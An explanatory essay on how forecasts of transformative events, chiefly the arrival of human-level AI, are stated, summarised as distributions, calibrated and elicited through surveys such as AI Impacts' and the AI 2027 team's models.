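# Forecasting transformative events: single dates, probability distributions and their calibration

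## What a forecast of a transformative event claims

A forecast of a transformative event estimates when or whether an event will occur that has few or no precedents and would change civilisation as a whole. Many recent forecasts of this kind concern the arrival of AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A large nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than any on record would also qualify. Heads of AI companies, academic researchers and members of public forecasting websites all make such forecasts. They give either a point forecast, which is one value such as a single year, or a distributional forecast, which spreads probability over all possible values, including "never".

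Meteorologists and economists have used probability distributions in their forecasts for decades. The Bank of England, for example, publishes its inflation forecasts as distributions. Public discussion of AI still mostly uses single years, and a single year can represent several different claims.

### What "in 2030" might mean

Someone who says "human-level AI will arrive in 2030" may mean that 2030 is more likely than any other year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this kind of claim in January 2025, when he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares his statement with others in which the year means something else. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave 2045 for the full automation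 of remote work, meaning that he thought it as likely to happen by then as later.

A year can also be an outer limit. A month after his first statement, Amodei added that the kind of AI he had in mind would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". In other cases, the year may only be the setting of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025, and many readers took its title as a prediction. His group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that its members had never been confident of that year. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was already 2028.

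These differences have caused errors in news reports. When the group released a new forecasting model around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers had compared his old most likely year with either a new halfway point or a third quantity, the model's output when every input was set to its middle value. His halfway point had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shorter delay than the headlines implied.

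Kokotajlo and Amodei have both given 2030 as a date for very capable AI, though they define it differently. Amodei was nearly sure it would arrive by then, while Kokotajlo gave it even odds. Someone who heard only "2030" from each would conclude that they agreed.

### Reading a distribution

Kokotajlo's figure is for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and he has published the full probability distribution behind it. The Forethought essay summarises the distribution as of early 2026, partly by US presidential term. The table below shows sums of those figures.

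| By | Chance that it has arrived | Chance that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 90% |
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 76% | 24% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% | 10% |

Kokotajlo's group said in the *Q2 5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates had since moved slightly earlier.

The middle column gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by each date. A percentile is the date by which that probability reaches a given level. The 10th percentile here is 2027, because Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on arrival by then, and the median, or 50th percentile, is 2030. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, 2027, to the 90th, some point after 2050, leaving a 10% chance on either side. The right-hand column gives the survival function, the probability that the event has not happened by each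 date. The name comes from studies of how long patients live. If F(t) is the cumulative probability at time t, the survival function is S(t) = 1 − F(t).

The mode is the single most likely date. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. A forecaster can therefore name a most likely year and still think the event probably will not have happened by that year. The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. If the same distribution is divided into presidential terms, the most likely term is January 2029 to January 2033, with 35%, although the most likely single year falls in the term before it.

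The mean is the average date, with each date weighted by its probability. It is sensitive to the far end of the distribution. In the table, 24% of the probability lies after January 2037. If a forecaster changed the average date of those late arrivals from 2045 to 2100, the mean of the whole distribution would move about 13 years later (24% of 55 years), while the median and the mode would stay the same. If a forecast includes a 20% chance that the event never happens, its survival function levels off at 20% instead of falling to zero. The forecast then has no finite mean date and no 90th percentile, though it still has a median.

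A median given only as a year doesn't specify when in that year it falls. When the AI Futures Project charted its members' past forecasts, it chose to treat a forecast of "2030" as the middle of that year.

### Calibration and sharpness

A single outcome rarely contradicts a probability. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, since 30% of such days should be dry. Checking the forecaster's probabilities requires many days of forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The statistician A. P. Dawid gave this definition in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982).

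Real forecasts come close to perfect calibration without reaching it. *What's the chance of rain?* compares forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with what happened in the western United States between April and September. When the channel forecast a 30% chance of rain, rain fell 29% of the time. When it forecast 70%, rain fell 80% of the time, so those forecasts were too low. When it forecast 60%, rain fell only 36% of the time across all lead times, mainly because forecasts made eight and nine days ahead were poor; for forecasts made one day ahead, the figure was 58%.

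A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), checked almost 13 million forecasts for 734 American weather stations over two years. Rain or snow fell in about 22% of the 12-hour periods in their data. A forecaster could look up that base rate, the long-run frequency of the event, and forecast a 22% chance for every period. Over 1,000 periods, about 220 would be wet, so the forecaster would be calibrated. But the forecast would be the same in drought and in storm, so it wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

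A second forecaster studies the sky. She says 70% for 250 of the periods, of which 175 turn out wet, and 6% for the other 750, of which 45 turn out wet. Her total is also 220 wet periods and she is also calibrated, but her listeners can use her forecasts to plan. Her forecasts are sharper, meaning that her probabilities lie nearer to 0% and 100%. A perfectly sharp forecaster would use only those two values and, as Bickel and colleagues note, would generally not be well calibrated.

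Both ideas carry over to dates and other quantities. If someone issues many 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true value, and narrower intervals make the forecasts sharper. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) used a simulation to show that forecasts can perform equally well on a calibration check but differ in sharpness. Each of the 10,000 trials drew a starting condition and then an outcome scattered around it. One forecaster knew the starting condition, while another knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and gave the same wide distribution every time. Outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of both forecasters' distributions, so this check of calibration could not distinguish them, but the informed forecaster's 80% intervals were about 30% narrower.

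Gneiting and colleagues proposed a rule that forecasters still cite, which is that a forecast should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) gives this as a central objective of the field. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a sharp forecast. Putting 100% on human-level AI arriving in 2030 is perfectly sharp, and a point forecast of 2030 makes the same claim if a listener takes it literally. Readers can judge a forecast's sharpness on the day it is published, but they can't check calibration until they can compare forecasts with outcomes.

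Ord's distribution for transformative AI, which he defines differently from Kokotajlo, has an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. Kokotajlo's interval runs from about 1 year to something over 25, so his distribution is clearly sharper. Whether the extra sharpness is justified depends on his calibration, which the method has trouble establishing.

### Why these events are hard to check

A rain forecaster learns the answer the next day and can adjust before the next forecast. After a few years, every row of the calibration table contains hundreds of days. Human-level AI will arrive once or never, so it can supply at most one entry. An arrival in 2029 or 2040 would fall inside Kokotajlo's 80% interval, but it would not show that his probabilities were right. An arrival in 2090 would fall outside the interval, but it would not show that they were wrong, because a well-calibrated forecaster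 expects to miss one such interval in five.

An event without precedent also has no base rate, whereas the dull forecaster with the 22% had two years of weather records to count. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe this gap for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI at about human level, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They note that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so nobody has a track record on that question. Forecasters do have records on short, well-specified questions, such as whether an AI system will pass 90% on a given exam by next year. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person may be well calibrated on those and poorly calibrated on a vague question decades out. That caution seems right to me, though it doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over.

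Forecasts of a distant event can't be checked against the outcome for years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 (his group infers this from a 30% chance he gave for 2040), 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. He changed his mind because of arguments and the progress of AI, and he never had an outcome by which to judge which of the three medians was best. A forecaster's own confidence can't replace that check. Dawid proved that anyone who makes forecasts in sequence, using probabilities that obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. He regarded this as an embarrassment for the theory, since no realistic forecaster should be so sure.

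A forecast also needs a way to decide whether the event has happened. A rain gauge provides one for rain, but Ord compares reaching AGI to climbing a mountain whose top is in the clouds. From the valley, hikers can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, but on the slope the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot agree on when they entered it. He notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* already argued that current AI should count as AGI, and he disagrees.

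People can also draw the boundary in different places. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from when it is widely used in products and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### When, whether and how bad

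Forecasts of transformative events can address whether an event will happen, when it will happen and how large its effects will be, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In an example from the Forethought essay, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. This forecast addresses whether the event will happen, by giving its probability by a deadline. The mayor still does not know when in the year to expect an eruption or how bad it would be, and light ashfall calls for different plans from lava in the main street.

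A full distribution over dates includes a probability for every deadline. Kokotajlo's table, for example, gives a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. But a probability for a single deadline doesn't determine the full distribution. Someone who says only "50% by 2030" may think that if AI hasn't arrived by then, it will come in the early 2030s, or that it probably never will.

A forecast of how bad an event would be also needs a distribution, in this case over a loss such as the number of deaths. Suppose one forecast for the next decade gives a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and another gives a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. Each implies an average of one million deaths, but hospitals would have to prepare for very different emergencies. The average is even less useful when losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total.

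Reports about AI often treat these questions as one. One of the articles that Kokotajlo's group objected to was a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The delayed dates were for AI reaching certain levels of ability. To forecast when humanity would be destroyed, a forecaster would also need to estimate how likely such AI is to do harm on that scale and how long after its arrival the harm would come.

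## Choosing between a single date and a distribution

A forecaster who has a distribution in mind can still publish just one year from it. A single year is easy to remember and fits in a headline. It leaves out more information when the distribution is wide or lopsided.

### What a single date leaves out

Forecasters often model a waiting time with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The wait can never be negative, and the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The distribution's parameters are the bell curve's centre, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. The median wait is e^μ, the mode is e^(μ − σ²) and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

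Suppose a forecaster puts the median at 10 years from now and sigma at 1. The mode is then 10/e, or 3.7 years, and the mean is 10√e, or 16.5 years. The table gives the main figures, with and without a 10% chance that the event never happens.

| | Event sure to happen eventually | 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Mode | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Median | 10 years | 11.5 years |
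| Mean | 16.5 years | none |
| 90th percentile | 36 years | none |

Setting aside the chance that the event never happens, the forecaster could honestly answer "in about 4 years" (the mode), "in 10 years" (the median) or "in about 16 years" (the mean). Yet she gives the event only a 16% chance of happening by the mode. The median is also a poor guide to the actual date, since the chance that the event happens within a year of it is only 8%.

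Adding a 10% chance of "never" scales every arrival probability down by a tenth. The median therefore moves to 11.5 years, the date by which the original curve reached 50/90, or 55.6%. The mean and the 90th percentile no longer have finite values. The mode doesn't change, so someone who hears only the mode can't tell that the event might never happen.

A second forecaster might also have a median of 10 years but a sigma of 0.25. Her 80% interval runs from 7.3 to 13.8 years, and she gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of arrival within three years, while the first forecaster gives 11%. Both would say "10 years" if asked for one number, but only the first has a reason to start preparing now.

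Adding the median lengths of separate stages also doesn't generally give the median of the total. If an event needs two independent stages, one after the other, and each has a lognormal length with a median of 10 years and a sigma of 1, the median total is about 25 years rather than 20, because a very long stage delays the total by more than a short one can bring it forward. This matters for models that build a date out of many steps. The AI Futures Project notes that setting every input of its model to its median sometimes gives a date significantly different from the median of its simulations.

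Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at the level of top human experts is lopsided in the same way. Counted from early 2026, its 10th percentile is roughly 1 year away, its median roughly 4 years and its 90th percentile more than 25 years. In the lognormal example, the median is 3.6 times the 10th percentile, and the 90th percentile is 3.6 times the median. Kokotajlo's median is about 4 times his 10th percentile, but his 90th percentile is more than 6 times his median, so he gives a long delay even more probability than a lognormal would.

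Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that a policymaker who understood this curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will come. He concedes that this understates what the curve conveys, but thinks it a much better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five years. The distribution favours some dates over others, but a government that prepared only for the most likely presidential term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

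### What *AI 2027* claimed about dates

*AI 2027* presents a month-by-month scenario as a "best guess", with predictive accuracy as the goal. In the story, AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers arrives in 2027 and then speeds up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, summarises the rest of the timeline, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028.

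Kokotajlo's median had already moved past 2027 by publication. Alexander said the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would leave about a one-in-five chance of anything faster.

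A companion document gave the distributions. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. They published these overall forecasts alongside the scenario:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
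| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All three medians fall after 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that 2027 was nonetheless one of the most likely years in every version of their models. Their forecasts assumed no war, pandemic or other large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, and no disruption to supplies. A reader who thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they accept everything else in the models.

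FutureSearch's forecasters later explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they expected much slower progress than the scenario's authors did, and that their view was close to similar crowd forecasts. The median forecasts in the publication therefore differed by five years, although many people remember it for a single year.

Since November 2025, *AI 2027* has included a note in its opening that distinguishes its authors' most likely year from their medians. The AI Futures Project has also acknowledged that it did not report the old medians very prominently. Its newest forecasts, in the *Q2 2026 timelines update*, come from a different model, in which the group has somewhat more confidence.

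A scenario has to be set at some time, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But a detailed scenario is much less likely to be right than its date. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

### From disagreement to breadth

Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, and he gives two reasons in the Forethought essay. The first is that well-informed people disagree by decades. A forecaster with a narrow range gives almost no chance that someone on the other side sees the matter more clearly, although between two equally good judges, the other one does half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

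His second reason is that many of these people already have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Their medians differed greatly, but their curves had the same skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord also cites Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

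Disagreement between forecasters can make a combined forecast broad. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 5 years and another a median of 20, both with lognormal distributions and a sigma of 0.5. Their 80% intervals are 2.6 to 9.5 years and 10.5 to 38 years, which don't overlap. Someone who trusts them equally can average their probabilities for each date, which gives an 80% interval of 3.3 to 30 years. On the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the combined forecast's variance comes from the gap between the forecasters and a third from the uncertainty within each forecast.

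The combined median is 10 years, which falls outside both forecasters' intervals. Each gives the event only about a 6% chance of arriving within a year of that date. If someone settled the dispute by publishing a single compromise date, neither forecaster would find that date likely.

Ord's argument assumes that the people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. A forecaster may have reason to think she is better placed, such as a better record on related questions. But giving even a little weight to a rival's view can widen her range a lot, so she would need to be very sure of her advantage to keep a narrow one. If the first forecaster in the example gives 80% of the weight to her own view and 20% to her rival's, her median only moves from 5 years to 5.9, but the upper end of her 80% interval doubles from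 9.5 to about 20 years.

Disagreement among forecasters is a weaker reason to use a distribution when they define the event differently. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their latest dates for different milestones, and Ord used a third, AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Averaging the three dates would treat differences of definition as uncertainty about a single event. The 2023 comparison avoids this problem because all three forecasters answered the same question.

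A forecaster can also widen her distribution twice for the same reason. If it already allows for her peers' views, averaging it with their distributions counts those views again. If everyone published only a blend, readers could not tell what each person concluded from the evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic dealt with this by publishing their models' outputs separately from their overall forecasts. Jurkovic's 80% interval from one model was 2025 to 2033, while his overall interval ended in 2040, so readers could see how much he allowed for the model being wrong.

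Peer disagreement therefore obliges most people to widen their distributions, at least when they plan, though they don't have to hide their own conclusions. It doesn't determine how much wider those distributions should be. Ord's median is 2038, and the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil doesn't require Ord's 80% interval to extend to 100 years rather than 50, so that choice needs another justification.

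Two broad distributions can also disagree about how likely an event is in the next few years. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, while Kokotajlo gives his milestone a 50% chance by 2030. Ord's milestone is more demanding, which explains some of the gap, but a funder choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one would still want to know which estimate to use.

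### The case for a sharp date

People who make dated predictions often defend them by saying that such predictions can be proved wrong. *AI 2027* describes claims about the future as frustratingly vague, and expresses the hope that concrete predictions will let people work out years later who was right. Lifland gave a related motive in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), saying that the *AI 2027* team didn't know of good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. A detailed scenario can also raise questions that a probability distribution over dates leaves out, such as what a government would do if it learned that a company had automated its own research.

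Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, though it puts the chance of powerful AI arriving by early 2027 at about 6%. It asks for more precision, including predictions about intermediate developments, and defines Anthropic's claim more exactly so that events can confirm or refute it.

These are good reasons to be definite, but a date alone is harder to refute than it seems. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would happen by the end of that year, so his forecast will have lost little if it doesn't. Amodei risks much more by saying "almost certainly no later than 2030". Suppose "almost certainly" means 95%, and a rival who defines the event the same way says 50%. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the rival will have given that outcome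 ten times the probability Amodei did (50% against 5%), which is strong evidence in the rival's favour. Putting a lot of probability before a deadline makes a forecast testable, and a full distribution can do that as well as a single date.

A single date is also attractive because organisations need specific dates for their deadlines. But the best deadline depends on the relative harm of being late or early. Suppose a team is building a safeguard that must be ready before the event. If each year of being late causes a loss L and each year of being early causes a loss E, the team minimises its expected loss by choosing the date by which the event has a probability of E/(E + L). When L is nine times E, that date is the 10th percentile, or 2.8 years in the lognormal example. When L and E are equal, it is the median, 10 years.

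The best date to take from a forecast depends on how much a planner loses by being early compared with being late. Someone who publishes only the median chooses that date for every reader, as if they all lost equally either way.

### The objection from false precision

A distribution can also mislead because it gives a probability for every year, and the forecaster may have had no good reason to choose those numbers over others. One critic of the *AI 2027* forecasts made this objection in an online exchange. The critic accepts that beliefs about unprecedented events should be probabilistic, and objects to the exactness of the curves, not their narrowness. A forecaster can be very uncertain about the date and still state her median, say 2031, more exactly than her evidence allows.

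If both 40 and 50 feel like reasonable values for a median and a forecaster can't find a reason to prefer either, the critic would have her report the whole range, because choosing 45 would invent a preference. She may still be able to rule some values out. For example, the critic says that current progress makes a median of 2060 for human-level AI unreasonable. The range should be wider the further the event is from anything on which people have tested their intuitions.

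One of the models behind the scenario used the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, with a central estimate that it doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon that a superhuman coder needs was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks.

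At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 37 months. Lifland gave these two patterns equal probability, 45% each. Before the model's other adjustments, his central answer therefore differed by three years depending on which pattern held. The published curve blends the two cases, so a reader can't see from it how much the forecast depends on that judgement.

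Lifland revised this model a month after publication in response to feedback, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. In December 2025 he and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They defended the practice by arguing that the evidence is too thin for anyone to extrapolate conclusively without it. The defence has some force because they published their inputs, so a critic who rejects one can change it and see how the date changes, which is impossible with an unexplained "2027".

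Reporting a range also has a drawback. Suppose a forecaster thinks that any median from 8 to 15 years is defensible, with a sigma of 1. Her chance of arrival within five years is then anywhere from 14% to 32%. If a city should take some precaution whenever that chance is above 20%, it can't decide from her forecast whether to act. A single median would settle the decision, but she couldn't justify choosing 10 years, which gives 24%, over 12 years, which gives 19%. With the range, the city can at least see that the decision is close and that the forecaster's knowledge doesn't settle it.

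This objection doesn't support giving a single date, which specifies the median just as exactly as a curve does and also hides the spread. It supports a less precise distribution, in which the author gives a few percentiles, each as a range where necessary.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

How much precision people can justify is partly an empirical question, and there is good evidence on short-range political forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, opens with the American plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

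Friedman and colleagues then tested whether exact percentages contain information that vaguer terms lose. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a government-funded forecasting tournament. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They measured each group's accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again.

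| Number of bins | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7, equal in width | 2% | 40% |
| 7, as US intelligence guidelines define them | 0.7% | 6% |

Rounding increased the error of superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, by such large percentages partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns the 2% into 25% and the error into 0.0625. The median increase in superforecasters' error with two bins was 142%, which was smaller than the average increase. Friedman and colleagues estimated that the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

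The result counts against the view that numerical probabilities for political events never add information, but it gives less support to exact numbers for rare events. Rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates, those below about 14% or above about 86%, to the midpoints of seven equal bins slightly reduced the typical error. The improvement was larger on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The difference between estimates of 1% and 5% was evidently not informative for most forecasters, although it was for superforecasters.

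The finding may not extend to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. The benefit of precision held across the time spans in the data, but Friedman and colleagues caution that the data can't show whether it holds over several years. The questions also had to be clear enough for someone to judge the outcome, and it is hard to write such questions about AGI.

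Practice may matter even more. People who had answered more questions could make finer distinctions, as could people who had taken the organisers' one-hour training in probability. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. The effect of answering more questions may be partly statistical, since small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. But if precision does come from practice with feedback, someone forecasting a one-off event decades ahead has little chance to develop it.

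The study also does not test the critic's proposal. Friedman's team replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, reasoning that if all values in a range are equally likely, the expected value is the midpoint. But a forecaster who reports 14% to 32% because she has no basis for choosing within that range declines to assume that its values are equally likely.

The tournament shows that rounding can lose real information that nobody can recover afterwards. But a forecaster can record her exact numbers for later checking and publish rounded ones. For a date decades away, "a 10% chance within about three years, even odds within 10 to 15 and a 10% chance of never" would tell readers far more than "2038" and claim less precision than a curve with a separate figure for every year.

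## Defining the event and obtaining the probabilities

To publish a distribution, a forecaster must first state what would count as the event. She must then ask people for probabilities or build a model, turn the results into a curve, and allow for the chance that her method is wrong. Each step can shift the forecast by years or decades. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and outsiders can inspect its questions and much of its data to see how large these effects are.

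### Fixing what counts

A resolution criterion is a rule for deciding later whether the event has happened. Surveys about human-level AI have used very different criteria. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, later extended to 2023) lists 20 surveys. One from 2009 asked when AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation. A few years later, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine could pass the Turing test long before it met their criterion.

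AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, since companies might take years to adopt them. They are also asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a reader who expects a war or a ban on AI research would need to add time to the survey's dates.

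*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine learning researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median date was 2059. Three years earlier, an AI Impacts survey that asked about every task gave 2061, so the easier criterion produced almost the same date. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, or respondents may have had a general idea of "human-level AI" in mind and paid little attention to the exact wording.

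Some researchers think the event has already happened, given a loose enough criterion. In 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% answered that such AI exists.

### Tasks and occupations

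AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, even though the two events seem similar, since an occupation consists of tasks. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

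Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation later than HLMI. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Before the question about full automation, respondents also had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific occupations may make full automation seem further away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in the survey's preprint that some respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or have predicted when machines would be adopted despite being instructed not to.

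The latest AI Impacts survey shows the same gap. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new median dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. The HLMI date moved five years earlier in about a year, after moving 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so 2042 describes opinion at the end of 2024. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts used to draw up its list.

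Most people hear only the earlier of each pair of dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. He proposes combining the answers to both questions, which puts the median at 2073. This prevents writers from choosing whichever date suits them, but the result is a compromise between answers to two questions that respondents treated very differently. The 69-year gap between the two dates is evidence that many researchers have no settled view about when AI will be able to do all human work.

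### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and gives each respondent only one. Half receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate in how many years HLMI will be that likely. The other half receive fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate the probability that HLMI will arrive within each. A person with a complete distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way. The median answers in 2023 were as follows.

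| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed time | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% likely | in 5 years | within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% likely | in 20 years | within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% likely | in 50 years | within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance over the same period. The gap was larger for full automation of labour. The typical respondent asked for a year gave it a 50% chance within 70 years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave it a 10% chance within 50 years.

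Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing alone can shift dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The effect on HLMI in 2023 was slightly greater. AI Impacts' combined forecasts put even odds 17 years away for the half of the sample given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for the half given fixed years. The published date of 2047 weights the two halves equally because nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The effect also appeared in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, so a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

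The wording may affect the answers because people take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone asked about a date 40 years away may conclude that such a long wait is normal. Whatever the cause, using both wordings at least shows readers how much the reported date depends on the wording, which can't be seen from one wording alone.

A less direct approach is to ask researchers how much progress they have seen and extrapolate from it. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own fields had come towards human level in 20 years. Most said 10% or less, which implies a total of 200 years or more at a constant pace. AI Impacts asked a much larger sample a similar question in 2023, and the median projection was 19 years. Researchers know more about past progress than about the future, but to answer these questions they still have to judge how far away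 human level is.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them to get a full distribution. It has done this since its first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). A gamma distribution is a curve for waiting times that starts at zero and usually has a long right tail. Its density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ), where k is the shape and θ is the scale. If a respondent gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, a computer finds the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where F is the gamma distribution's cumulative probability.

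A respondent who gave the median answers in the left half of the table would put the probability of the event at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same dates. The curve can then be used to estimate the probability for years the respondent wasn't asked about, such as 2035.

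A curve with two parameters can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski found that for about 15% of respondents the fitted curve departed badly from at least one of their answers. One respondent thought full arrival 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. This can happen because squared error penalizes a gap of 10 percentage points near certainty no more than the same gap near 50%. Adamczewski refitted everyone's answers with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The poor fits matter more for studying individual forecasters or the tails of their distributions.

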